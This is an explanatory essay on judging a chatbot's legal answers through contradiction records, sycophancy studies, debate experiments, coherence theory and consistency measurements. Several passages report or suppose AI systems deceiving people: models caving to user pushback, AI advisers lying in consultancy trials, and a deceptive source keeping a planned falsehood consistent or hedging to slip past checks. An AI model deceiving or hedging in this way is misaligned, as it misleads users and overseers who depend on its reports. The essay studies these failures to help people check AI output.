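Resolve demands are challenges too, so she needs to word them carefully. A good one gives the model an argument, that certain entries can't all be true, without favouring any of them. If she writes "You said 14 days and you said 30. Surely it's 30?", she has named the answer she wants, and the withdrawal that follows is much weaker evidence.

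### Defending a mistake

A model can also fail by refusing to change a wrong answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that the same model may both cling to an error and yield too easily.

In one experiment, Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It was then told what another, fictitious model had answered and how accurate that model was. When Gemma made its final choice, it could see its first answer in half of the conditions, and in the other half the answer was replaced with "xx". When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer in 85% of cases if that answer was hidden, but in only 39% if it was visible. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer. Seeing its answer also made Gemma more confident, although this gave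 it no new information. GPT-4o and o1-preview were also less likely to change answers they could see.

To check that Gemma wasn't just copying, the researchers gave it an easy task, picking the even number out of two, and replaced its visible answer with the wrong one. It changed the wrong answer about three-quarters of the time. So it was reading the question, but in the remaining quarter it stood by an error on a task that it could do perfectly. (These figures include cases where the adviser backed the wrong answer.)

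In the same experiment, Gemma overreacted to disagreement. With two options, an ideal reasoner should switch only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence. An adviser who is right half the time provides no information, so its advice should never change the reasoner's answer. But when Gemma's answer was hidden, it followed such an adviser more than half the time unless its own confidence was above 77%. When the adviser was right 70% of the time, this threshold rose to 96%. On average, contrary advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it by about the right amount.

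*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that factual sycophancy comes from a model's useful ability to learn from the conversation, but that this ability gives too much weight to a user's bare assertion. Suppressing sycophancy may therefore also make the model less responsive to good evidence. The paper also found that when a user's belief conflicted with a source that seemed reliable, models sided more often with the source. So if the tenant thinks the model is wrong, she should quote the lease or the statute rather than give her opinion.

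If the model still doesn't change its answer, she can try the argument in a new chat, where the model hasn't already given an answer. But Gemma's results suggest that the model may then give too much weight to whatever contradicts it. She should present the best argument for each figure, neutrally worded and without saying which one the model chose earlier, then repeat the test in another new chat with the arguments in the opposite order.

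## What a non-expert can do with the record

The tenant's record now shows what the model has said, what it has taken back and which changes came after a challenge. The record is worth keeping only if it helps her judge the answers better. No published experiment seems to have compared people given a commitment record with people given only the conversation. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people without subject knowledge questioned a model or read answers that happened to contradict themselves.

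### Questioning a model that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, put 192 people in much the same position as the tenant. Each participant answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. For each one, they stated how likely they thought each option was, chatted with a model, and then stated their probabilities again. They typically spent about seven minutes per question and couldn't look anything up. They knew the model was usually, but not always, right. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

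The instructions taught several of the techniques described earlier. They warned participants that the assistant was reluctant to contradict itself, and recommended resetting the chat to "cross-examine" it about specific facts in its explanations. So the experiment comes close to testing consistency checks on fresh copies, though without a written record. (The paper gives the 75% accuracy for a GPT-4 model from 2023 but names the older GPT-3.5 as the model that participants questioned, so it is uncertain which of the two the comparison concerns.)

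The researchers suspected that inconsistencies would surface more easily when the model's answer was wrong, so they predicted that participants would move towards it less. Participants did move less, but they still moved towards wrong answers. On average, the odds they gave to the model's answer rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong, which would take someone from 50% to 82% or 69%. The smaller shift may also have had other causes, since participants did slightly better than chance before the chat and the model sometimes argued for the right answer after all.

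Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% after it. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answer every time.

A rough count from the paper's figures suggests that participants lost more than they gained by departing from the model's answer. They gave 768 answers, 192 of them to questions the model had got wrong, and they got 72 of those 192 right. But their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must have got about 100 questions wrong that the model had got right.

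Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer to a question the model had gotten wrong. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer this time and didn't clearly contradict itself later. Another 12 successes were accidental or unrelated to what the model said. In the remaining 40, participants drew contradictory information out of the model, pieced together the right answer by probing it in different ways, or did both. Many of these participants exposed contradictions by asking targeted questions.

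This is the best direct evidence that non-experts can use contradictions to reject a wrong answer, but it covers only the successes. The researchers didn't analyse the 100 or so losses in the same way, and in some of them a contradiction may have led the participant to drop a correct answer.

Half of the participants saw the model's arguments for both options before the chat. When the model was wrong, they answered correctly more often than the other participants did. Over all questions, they scored 73% compared with 69%, a difference that could be chance. The researchers had not planned the first comparison, so it needs repeating. It still suggests that the tenant should ask the model for the best case for 14 days and for 30 days before she starts cross-examining it.

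Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competently deceptive model, or one whose mistaken claims are consistent with each other. Even the best questioner in their study may not have relied on contradictions. The researchers had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's questioning on 72 new questions, where it otherwise scored 75%. Imitating one participant, who had held particularly long conversations, raised the score to 84.9%. The researchers think the long exchanges worked by giving the model more steps in which to correct itself.

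### Longer conversations and worse answers

In a more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, people who could chat with a model outperformed both people alone and the model alone, and participants credited strategies such as cross-examination. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Participants who reset the chat at least once were also less likely to be right. On questions about a text, the length of the conversation made no difference.

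This weakens the case that cross-examination produced the good results, though it doesn't show that questioning a model makes people's answers worse. People presumably ask more when a question is hard or they have no idea of the answer, and they would do badly on those questions anyway. The good results may have come from participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest, which is enough for a person and a model to do better together than either does alone. The tenant can't do this with housing law because she doesn't know any of the answers herself.

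### Questioning a model that argues one side

In the consultancy experiments mentioned earlier, the judge's only adviser had to defend a wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that judges were right in 74% of consultancies with human advisers and 80% of those with AI advisers. Human advisers who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. With AI advisers, judges were right more often when the adviser defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). The paper suggests that the AI lied so badly that judges could catch it lying and infer the right answer.

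That advantage depended on clumsy models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. The researchers classified the 161 errors by cause. In 74 cases, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of an adviser who was defending the wrong answer, often despite asking questions to get it. In 14, the judge went along with an adviser despite having no plausible evidence. A record would have helped little in those 74 cases, because it can only contain what the adviser has said.

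Newer experiments do not show that people have become better at this. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among judges who began with mainstream views, 22.9% of judgements went from right to wrong after a consultancy, compared with 8.6% after a debate. Judges who stayed wrong after a consultancy also became more confident.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which non-experts judged claims about little-known technologies, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser. Their accuracy was 51% before the consultancy and 49% after it. In the debate condition, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, but that group started lower and so had more room to improve. The consultancy percentages are consistent with a group of only 80 people, so the experiment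 could have missed a modest benefit.

An ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to defend a wrong answer half the time, so these error rates don't apply to the tenant. The difference between the two formats is still relevant to her. In a debate, an opponent has a reason to point out the flaws in an argument, which the judge in a consultancy has to find alone. A list of contradictions shows her a few of the flaws an opponent would point out, but it adds no facts from outside the conversation.

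### When the contradiction is in plain sight

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people don't have to find the contradiction themselves. Each of the 308 participants answered eight two-option factual questions and saw a response to each question from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of the responses were wrong. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer.

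Some responses came with an explanation, and three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one explanation from Theta put more than two-thirds of South America's population in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. Participants agreed with wrong answers 83% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 70% of the time when it contradicted itself.

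Contradictions helped, but most people still accepted an answer that its own explanation refuted. The researchers thought most readers could notice these contradictions, because the responses were short and required no special knowledge. A contradiction between turns 6 and 16 of a conversation about housing law is harder to spot.

The result also calls for caution because Kim and colleagues didn't plant the contradictions, which occurred in the responses to only three questions. People may have found those questions easier for other reasons. In all three cases, the explanation also contained the facts needed to work out the right answer, whereas the tenant can't work it out from "14 days" and "30 days" alone. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted itself, so the experiment can't show how often a contradiction would make people reject a correct answer.

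*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) also found that people relied less on inconsistent responses. They gave the same answer as the model in 62% of those cases, compared with 75% across all responses. People who had watched a video presenting language models as machines gave the same answer as the model for 57% of inconsistent responses.

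People don't always treat disagreement between a model's answers as a warning. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) reports a study in which users saw several of a model's responses at once. Some compared the responses, but seeing several had no significant effect on how trustworthy or reliable users found the system. Some took disagreement as a sign that the model knew a lot, and they welcomed it more when they had asked for advice. Welcoming disagreement can be reasonable for a question like "Should I email or phone my landlord?" but not for one about a legal deadline, so a record should state when two answers cannot both be true.

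### How to present a contradiction

Suppose the tenant's record contains the conflict about small landlords from the first section. With invented turn numbers and an invented reply from the model, she could set it out like this:

| | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's words | "Landlords with fewer than five flats are exempt from the deposit rules." | "The deposit rules apply to your landlord." |
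| Turn | 6 | 16 |
| Status | Withdrawn at turn 18 | Current |
| What depends on it | Nothing | The 14-day deadline |

- **Missing step:** The landlord has three flats. The tenant said so at turn 9, and the model accepted it at turn 10.
- **Reply to the resolve demand (turn 18):** The model withdraws A. It explains that the exemption concerns a registration fee, but cites no source.

The exact words show whether someone dropped a "usually" on the way into the record, and the turn numbers let her find the context.

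The missing step is the part a non-expert is least likely to supply. Once it is written out, she can see three statements she could doubt, including her own about the flats.

The model's reply belongs at the end because it is a new claim that also needs checking. If the tenant read "exemption concerns a registration fee" first, she might stop looking at the conflict. The explanation may be correct, but so far it has no more support than the statement it replaced.

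A single consistency score would leave all of this out. Suppose the tenant has 40 entries, and two of the 780 pairs conflict. Her record is 99.7% consistent, whether the conflicts concern the deadline or the colour of the carpet. She could raise the score by asking more questions about the carpet. The homeowner's four entries would score 100%, because no two of them conflict. A score can help someone compare several models on the same questions, but it doesn't help the tenant decide what to ask next.

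However, detail alone may not change what people do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that set the claims in a model's answers about research papers beside the evidence for them. People trusted the model less when they used the display, but their reliance on its answers and their confidence did not change significantly. The study was small and concerned evidence rather than contradictions, but it is still a good reason to end each entry in the list of conflicts with a practical instruction, such as "Don't quote a deadline to the landlord until the statute settles whether the rules apply to him."

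### Trusting a clean record

A reader who finds no contradictions may conclude that the answers are right. In interviews that Kim and colleagues held before their experiment, participants said that one reason they grew more confident in an answer was that the model repeated it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a similar problem among 36 people who used an AI agent for programming tasks. They were often highly confident even when they had missed defects that caused no visible failure. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others misread evidence of it.

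Recording the checks as well as their results keeps the tenant from mistaking an untested claim for one that has passed a test. Next to "14 days", she might write "asked in three new chats, same answer each time", and next to "he can deduct cleaning costs", "never checked".

A non-expert should also check any claim she intends to act on against sources outside the conversation. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding links to sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% when the answers came without an explanation. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, so she needs to make sure she reads the source.

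How she searches may matter too. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, 106 people saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. On average, the research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Ten other people did the research without seeing an AI answer and were right 73% of the time, about as often as those who had seen one. The tenant should therefore search for "deadline for returning a deposit" before "14 days deposit", which will mostly turn up pages that agree with the model.

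### Rejecting everything after one slip

The opposite mistake is to throw out the whole conversation over one contradiction. If the model gives the tenant's old address as number 12 and later as number 21, it has certainly made a mistake, but she learns very little from this about the deadline. Rejecting good answers does harm, as it did to Recchia's participants, who lost more right answers than they gained.

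Before reading the list of conflicts, the tenant should write down the two or three claims her decision depends on. She can then trace each conflict through the "depends on" column to see whether it affects any of them. The mix-up about the address affects none, unless the model has used the address in a letter. The conflict about small landlords affects the deadline, so she should not rely on either claim until the conflict is resolved.

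A slip can also be a reason to check similar claims. If the model has given two different figures for one legal deadline, she should check the other deadlines in the record before relying on them. She has less reason to doubt its addition of her receipts, and she can check that herself.

### Taking the later statement for the true one

The later of two contradictory statements is not always the correct one, though readers may assume it is because people usually correct themselves toward the truth. Trusting the later statement would have worked on Theta's three contradictions, where the facts in the explanation refuted the answer given at the start. It would fail badly if the model changed its answer because the tenant complained, even if the model properly withdrew the earlier one.

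She can avoid this by checking her notes on what prompted each change, and leaving both statements open unless the reason was a new fact or a sound argument. She can also ask two or three friends who haven't read the conversation. She should show them the statements in random order, without turn numbers, along with the model's best argument for each. In the debate experiments by Carro and colleagues, majority votes of human judges were right 43% of the time before they read the debate and 63% afterwards. When judges discussed a debate after reading it, their accuracy stayed the same. So she should collect her friends' opinions separately and, if they disagree, leave the question open until she has found the statute.

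## Whether consistency is evidence of truth: the argument

A contradiction in the tenant's record proves that at least one entry is false, but it doesn't show which.

If k statements are jointly inconsistent, at least one of them must be false, so the expected number of false statements is at least 1. This expected number equals the sum of each statement's probability of being false, so the average of those probabilities is at least 1/k.

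For "14 days" and "30 days", the average probability that a statement is false is at least 1/2, and it may be higher because the true figure could be 21. The lower bound is 1/3 for the three statements about small landlords and only about 2% for the 45 statements about ten guests in nine bedrooms. The bound is higher for smaller sets, which is another reason to look for a minimal inconsistent set. If the tenant knows only that her 40 entries can't all be true, the bound is 1/40. Once she finds three that conflict, it rises to 1/3 for those three, and the conflict gives her no direct reason to doubt the other 37.

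She can't tell from the bound how much to doubt each statement. Suppose that before she noticed the conflict about small landlords, she was 99% sure that her landlord has three flats, 90% sure that small landlords are exempt, and 70% sure that the rules apply to him. If she treats the three statements as independent, she gave a probability of 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 62%, to all three being true, which she now knows is impossible. Ruling that out and rescaling the rest leaves her 97% sure of the flats, 73% sure of the exemption and 20% sure that the rules apply. Her confidence falls most in the statement she trusted least, but that ranking came from her initial estimates, not from the contradiction. Had she started with 70% for the exemption and 90% for the rules, the same contradiction would have left her 20% sure of the exemption and 73% sure that the rules apply.

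### What a passed check is worth

Many of her checks will turn up no contradiction. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is true by the likelihood ratio

P(pass if true) / P(pass if false).

Suppose she thinks an answer is 70% likely to be right and can run one of two hypothetical checks. True answers pass either check only 95% of the time, because a model can give a right answer and then get the follow-up question wrong. False answers pass the first check 90% of the time and the second check 20% of the time.

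| | False answers pass 90% of the time | False answers pass 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06 | 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75 |
| Her confidence after a pass | 71% | 92% |
| Likelihood ratio of a failure | 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5 | 0.05 / 0.80 ≈ 0.06 |
| Her confidence after a failure | 54% | 13% |

A pass on the first check is very weak evidence that an answer is true, because almost every answer passes, true or false. Even ten independent passes would raise her confidence only to 80%, less than a single pass on the other check would. A failure on the first check is still worth noticing.

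Rewording a question is often a weak check, because a model that has learned a wrong deadline will probably give it however she phrases the question. A better check tests the answer against something the model has learned separately. The model that gave an octahedron eight vertices also gave it three edges at each vertex, which is consistent with the first answer. A question about faces might have exposed the error. Eight vertices with three edges each make 12 edges, so by Euler's formula (vertices minus edges plus faces equals 2) the solid would have six faces, but most models have presumably learned that an octahedron has eight.

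Two answers with no logical connection, such as one about the deadline and one about the wording of a complaint, pass the consistency check whether or not they are true, so the ratio is exactly 1. For real checks, the ratio has to be measured, and the next section reports those measurements.

### Witnesses who agree

Philosophers have debated a more ambitious idea, that a belief is justified if it fits well with the believer's other beliefs. They call this fit *coherence*, and it requires more than consistency. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), borrow an example from the philosopher Laurence BonJour. "All ravens are black", "This bird is a raven" and "This bird is black" support one another. "This chair is brown", "Electrons are negatively charged" and "Today is Thursday" are consistent but unrelated.

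An old objection is that incompatible stories can be equally coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* calls this the alternative systems objection. For example, two chatbots could each give the tenant a fully consistent account of the law, one based on 14 days and the other on 30.

In 1946, C. I. Lewis gave the classic opposing argument, that agreement can be evidence of truth. He imagined unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report is weak evidence by itself, but "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely". There are many false stories a witness could tell, so witnesses who are all wrong will rarely pick the same one.

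The effect can be large. Suppose a thief has hidden a bag in one of 100 lockers. Each witness has a 10% chance of having seen which one, and otherwise names a locker at random. If one witness names locker 37, the probability that the bag is there rises from 1% to 11%. A second witness who independently names it raises the probability to 60%, and a third to 95%. With two lockers, two agreeing witnesses raise it from 50% to only 60%, because witnesses who guess often agree by luck. The tenant therefore learns more from agreement on "How many days does he have?" than on "Is it 14 days?", if wrong answers would vary. If every mistaken source gives 30, because 30 is a common period in law, she gains little from asking the open question.

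Lewis thought that agreement helps only if each witness has at least some credibility. BonJour claimed in 1985 that independent witnesses don't need any. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, showed that BonJour was wrong on the usual definition of independence. Under that definition, once we know whether the reported claim is true, one witness's report doesn't affect the probability of another's. If a witness is as likely to name locker 37 when the bag is elsewhere as when it is there, the report's likelihood ratio is 1. The ratios of independent reports multiply, so a hundred such witnesses would leave the probability that the bag is in locker 37 at 1%.

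The philosopher Michael Huemer published a similar proof in 1997 but later withdrew it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now prefers other definitions of independence and of lacking credibility, under which agreement between such witnesses can raise the probability of what they say. He has shown only that agreement can have this effect, according to the entry, and a critic could ask for a proof that it must. The tenant doesn't need to settle this, because chatbots get plenty of answers right and so their reports clearly have some credibility. She will find it harder to meet the other condition, that the reports are independent.

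### A longer story that fits together better

In 1994, Peter Klein and Ted Warfield made another argument against the link between coherence and truth. In their example, which Olsson retells, a detective has good evidence that Mr Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness reports seeing Dunnit two hundred miles away. The detective then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. Adding the belief that Dunnit has a twin makes the detective's beliefs fit together better, but it lowers the probability that all of them are true, because the new belief doesn't follow from the others.

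*On Behalf of the Coherentist* (Merricks 1995) accepts the proof. But the tenant, who mostly wants to know whether one particular deadline is right, can tolerate a lower probability that her whole record is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Bovens and Olsson with a more basic reply. Klein and Warfield left out the fact that somebody reported each statement, and that fact is also evidence.

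The encyclopedia gives the example of an animal called Tweety. Jane says that Tweety is a bird, Carl says that Tweety can't fly, and Rick says that Tweety is a penguin, which explains how Jane and Carl can both be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Tweety is one of 1,000 animals: 9 penguins, 1 other flightless bird, 490 birds that fly, and 500 flightless animals of other kinds. Before anyone speaks, the probability that Tweety is a flightless bird is 1%, and the probability that it is a penguin is 0.9%. Adding Rick's claim makes the story less probable, as Klein and Warfield said.

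Now suppose the witnesses are independent and each is four times as likely to make a statement if it is true as if it is false. After Jane and Carl have spoken, the probability that both are right is 3.9%. After Rick has spoken too, the probability that all three are right is 12.7%, so the longer story is more probable than the shorter one was before he spoke.

This works only because Rick had his own information. If he had heard the other two and made up the penguin to reconcile them, his statement would be no evidence. The probability that all three are right would then be 3.5%, slightly below the 3.9% for the first two alone. A chatbot that explains its own contradiction ("the 30 days were for furnished flats") is in much the same position as Rick would be if he had made up the penguin. Its record becomes consistent, but the tenant has one more claim to doubt. She can seek some independent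 support for the explanation by asking a fresh copy of the chatbot what decides the length of the period, without mentioning furniture.

### Why no coherence score tracks truth

One might still hope for a score that is always higher for the more probable of two sets of reports, as long as the sources are equally good. A natural candidate for two statements A and B is their overlap,

P(A and B) / P(A or B),

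which is 1 if they say the same thing and 0 if they exclude each other. The version for many statements divides the probability that all are true by the probability that at least one is. Olsson tests it on the roll of a die. In one case, two people report a one. In the other, 99 people report a one and a hundredth reports "a one or a two". The score is 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, yet anyone would be more confident of a one in the second.

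A cleverer formula won't help. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, compare two sets of three statements. Let a₀ be the probability, before any reports, that none of the three is false, a₁ that exactly one is, and so on. Let x be the chance that a source reports a statement if it is false, divided by the chance if it is true, so x is the likelihood ratio turned upside down. After independent sources have reported all three, the probability that all are true is

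a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³).

Each false statement requires one source to have made a mistake, which costs a factor of x.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| None false (a₀) | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one false (a₁) | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false (a₂) | 10% | 70% |
| All three false (a₃) | 55% | 5% |
| All true after reports from good sources (x = 0.1) | 61% | 65% |
| All true after reports from poor sources (x = 0.5) | 17% | 15% |

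Set B is more probable if the sources are good, and set A if they are poor. A coherence score depends only on the statements, not on who reports them. So it ranks the two sets the same way in both rows, and if it ranks either set higher, that ranking is wrong in one row. Olsson proved a related result in his 2005 book *Against Coherence* for two witnesses who say exactly the same thing. According to Huemer's 2006 review, the book's conclusion is that more coherence doesn't in general make truth more likely, even with other things equal.

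Some defenders of coherence accept the theorems and make a weaker claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, computer simulations by Staffan Angere found that, for almost all the established measures, the more coherent set was also the more probable one in most cases. Roche, in *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence*, argues that coherence raises the probability of truth, though the encyclopedia notes that the increase may be modest. Others want to hold more factors fixed when comparing two sets. This may preserve the link between coherence and truth, but the link becomes true by definition if enough factors are fixed. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, propose a new measure that tracks truth better than its rivals, and say that coherence is likely to be our best guide when more direct evidence is unavailable. The tenant can usually consult a lease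 and a statute, which are more direct evidence.

The theorems count against ranking chatbots' accounts of the law by a consistency score, but they do little to weaken the case for the single check. If two sources are independent and each is partly reliable, their agreement on a claim makes it more probable than either report alone would.

### One witness asked twice

Bovens and Hartmann describe two ways in which sources can fail to be independent. In their murder case, one source says that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The fit between these reports is impressive unless the sources agreed on the story beforehand, or all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the knife and the affair from it.

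Asking one model twice provides much less evidence than asking two independent sources. Two fresh copies can't exchange information, but they had the same training, so they can make the same mistakes. Suppose that the model answers "14 days" 90% of the time if that is right and 15% of the time if it is wrong. Starting from 50%, the tenant should be 86% confident after one such answer. If an equally good and independent source gave the same answer, she could be 97% confident. But a second copy of the model might repeat the figure 98% of the time if it is right and 90% of the time if it is wrong, in which case her confidence should rise only to 87%.

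The repetition can expose an answer that the model picked more or less at random, but not an error that the model has learned. If most of a model's errors were of the first kind, false answers would pass much less often.

The second kind of dependence affects checks on consequences. If one answer states that the landlord has 14 days from the return of the keys on 3 March, and a later one states that the last day is 17 March, the model probably calculated the date from the 14-day figure. Their agreement shows only that the arithmetic was correct, because a date calculated from a false figure would have passed the check too.

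Agreement from another company's model is closer to independent evidence, though the two models may have learned from the same sources. If both learned the deadline from the same outdated web page, they will agree on it for that reason. The tenant can ask each model for its source and check whether they differ.

### What the study of human witnesses adds

Courts have long relied on comparing a witness's statements with one another. Fisher, Vrij and Leins (2013) write in *Does testimonial inconsistency indicate memory inaccuracy and deception?* that inconsistency is the reason people most often give for discrediting others. People take it as a sign of a poor memory or of a liar who can't keep the story straight. An article on courtroom myths in In-Mind's *Seeing and Believing* notes that American judges instruct juries to consider consistency. Stanley and Benjamin (2016) cite a mock trial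 in *That's not what you said the first time* in which jurors who heard inconsistent testimony were less likely to convict.

Stanley and Benjamin found surprisingly little research on whether consistent recall is accurate recall, and the existing results are mixed. Brewer, Potter and colleagues (1999), in *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy*, compared what witnesses said in separate interviews. The number of contradictions and the overall agreement between interviews each helped to predict how accurate a witness was overall. But neither consistency nor accuracy about one aspect of the event predicted accuracy about the others, or overall.

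So a witness who contradicts himself about the getaway car has made a mistake about the car, and a lawyer who dismisses his description of the robber for that reason is going beyond the evidence. This fits the 1/k bound, which covers only the members of the inconsistent set, and supports the earlier advice not to reject a deadline because the model mixed up two house numbers.

*When does inconsistency matter?*, CREST's guide for interviewers, says that only certain types of inconsistency are associated with more memory errors. Lawyers often treat one type, *reminiscence*, as an error. In reminiscence, a witness reports something at trial that he left out when the police first questioned him, but the new information need not conflict with anything he said before. Similarly, a chatbot that first mentions an exception for furnished flats in its fifth answer contradicts itself only if an earlier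 answer ruled the exception out.

These findings are about human memory, which changes between interviews. A model's training normally stays the same between chats, though the wording of its answers varies partly by chance. The studies are therefore a reason not to judge a whole account by one slip, but they don't measure how often a consistent chatbot is right.

### Sources that aim at consistency

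So far the source has answered each question as it came. A source that tries to be consistent, or whose developers trained it to be, can pass more checks without being right more often. The table again uses the tenant's 70% and the stronger of the two checks. All the figures are invented.

| How the source answers | True answers pass | False answers pass | Her confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
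| Directly, in fresh chats | 95% | 20% | 92% |
| With a hedge in half of the cases that would have been conflicts | 97.5% | 60% | 79% |
| After reading its earlier answers | 99% | 90% | 72% |
| According to a planned falsehood | 95% | 99% | 69% |

Hedging lets a model pass consistency checks it would otherwise fail. If its earlier answer was "14 days" and its next would have been "30", answering "the period can vary" instead avoids the contradiction. In the second row, 80% of false answers would have failed, but hedging lets half of those pass, which raises the pass rate for false answers from 20% to 60%. Recording hedged answers as "no commitment" keeps them from counting as passes.

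A model that can see its earlier answers, as in any long chat, can match them whether they were right or wrong. Some systems are designed to do this. The solver with repair that Salla and colleagues tested improved consistency far more than accuracy, so a consistent set of answers from such a system is probably weaker evidence of truth than one from the same model working without help. Consistency still helps someone who has to act on all the answers together, but asking a fresh copy of the model, which can't see the earlier answers, is a better test of whether they are true.

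Planned falsehoods are the hardest to detect by checking for consistency. Olsson remarks that a well-composed novel may be far more coherent than reality. Lewis had already excluded stories that someone invents as a whole, and he thought it absurd that unreliable reporters could serve the truth if they "got together and fudged their stories into agreement". A source with a prepared story knows which answers depend on the false one and changes them all to match. It can also choose a falsehood that affects few other answers. An honest source sometimes contradicts itself by mistake. If true answers fail a check more often than planned falsehoods do, a pass is slight evidence against the answer, which is why the last row ends at 69%, below the tenant's starting figure.

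A record can't show whether a model is following such a plan. But a false story is easy to keep consistent only while its author controls every statement in it. A model that has built its account around a false 30-day deadline can make its own dates agree but can't change a clause in the lease or the wording of the statute. Once the tenant adds these to the set of statements, the story has to be consistent with them too.

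## Whether consistent answers are right more often: the measurements

To measure how well consistency predicts correctness, researchers need questions with known answers. They ask a model each question in several ways and count how often its right answers stay the same and how often its wrong ones do.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, did this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They drew 200 questions from each of four finance collections. Two come from the two lowest levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst exam, and one from an exam for market technicians. The fourth, FinQA, asks for calculations from financial tables and has no answer options.

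Another model wrote variants of each question, using up to ten kinds of variation with three variants each. Some variants reworded the question, translated it or shuffled the options, and others added true background or irrelevant text. Each observation combines the tested model's answer to the original question, marked right or wrong, with a score for how well that answer agreed with its answers to three variants of one kind. A score of at least 0.8 out of 1 counted as consistent. The 23,170 observations fall into four cells:

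| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 94% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 66% |

Consistent answers were right much more often. But the models were right 91% of the time overall, so these percentages don't carry over to subjects where the models are less accurate. The likelihood ratio, derived in the previous section, carries over better. Consistent answers made up 92.5% of the 21,156 right answers and 60.2% of the 2,014 wrong ones. Consistency therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 92.5/60.2, or about 1.5. Inconsistency divides them by 39.8/7.5, or about 5.

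| Confidence before the check | After consistent answers | After inconsistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 16% |
| 70% | 78% | 30% |
| 91% | 94% | 66% |

If the tenant thinks an answer is as likely right as wrong, a passed check should raise her confidence only to 61%, while a failed check should lower it to 16%. In the last row, which uses the models' own starting point, an inconsistent answer was still right two times out of three. So when a model contradicts itself on a subject it knows well, that is a reason to look the matter up rather than assume the first answer was false.

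Keeping only the consistent answers cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. Someone who looked up only the answers that failed a consistency check would still miss 60% of the errors.

### How far to trust these figures

The 23,170 observations come from only 800 questions, so each question appears about 29 times on average. A question that a model always gets wrong can add an error under every kind of variation. The ratio of 1.5 is therefore less certain than it would be if the observations were independent.

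Zhang and colleagues also report that the result hardly depends on the threshold for consistency, and that 77.7% of the consistent errors were identical in every variant. Neither finding adds much. Each multiple-choice observation has four answers, and if one differs, the score falls to 0.59, so any threshold between 0.6 and 1 requires four identical answers. The other 271 consistent errors were not identical in every variant. That is also the number of consistent errors on FinQA, where two answers can presumably agree without being written the same way.

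Negating a question changes its right answer, so a model that repeats its original answer is wrong. A model that correctly changes its answer may be counted as inconsistent, depending on how the score treats the change. Only 42 of the 1,213 consistent errors involved negation, so negated questions can't have inflated that count much, but they may have added right answers to the inconsistent row.

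A mistake in an answer key also looks like a consistent error, because a model that gives the right answer however the question is phrased will be marked wrong every time. The researchers chose professional exams partly for their reliable keys, so mistaken keys probably explain few of the errors.

The share of errors that were consistent varied a lot, even within finance:

| Collection | Errors | Consistent errors | Share |
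|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst exam, level 1 | 515 | 248 | 48% |
| Analyst exam, level 2 | 542 | 317 | 58% |
| Market technician exam | 630 | 377 | 60% |
| FinQA | 327 | 271 | 83% |

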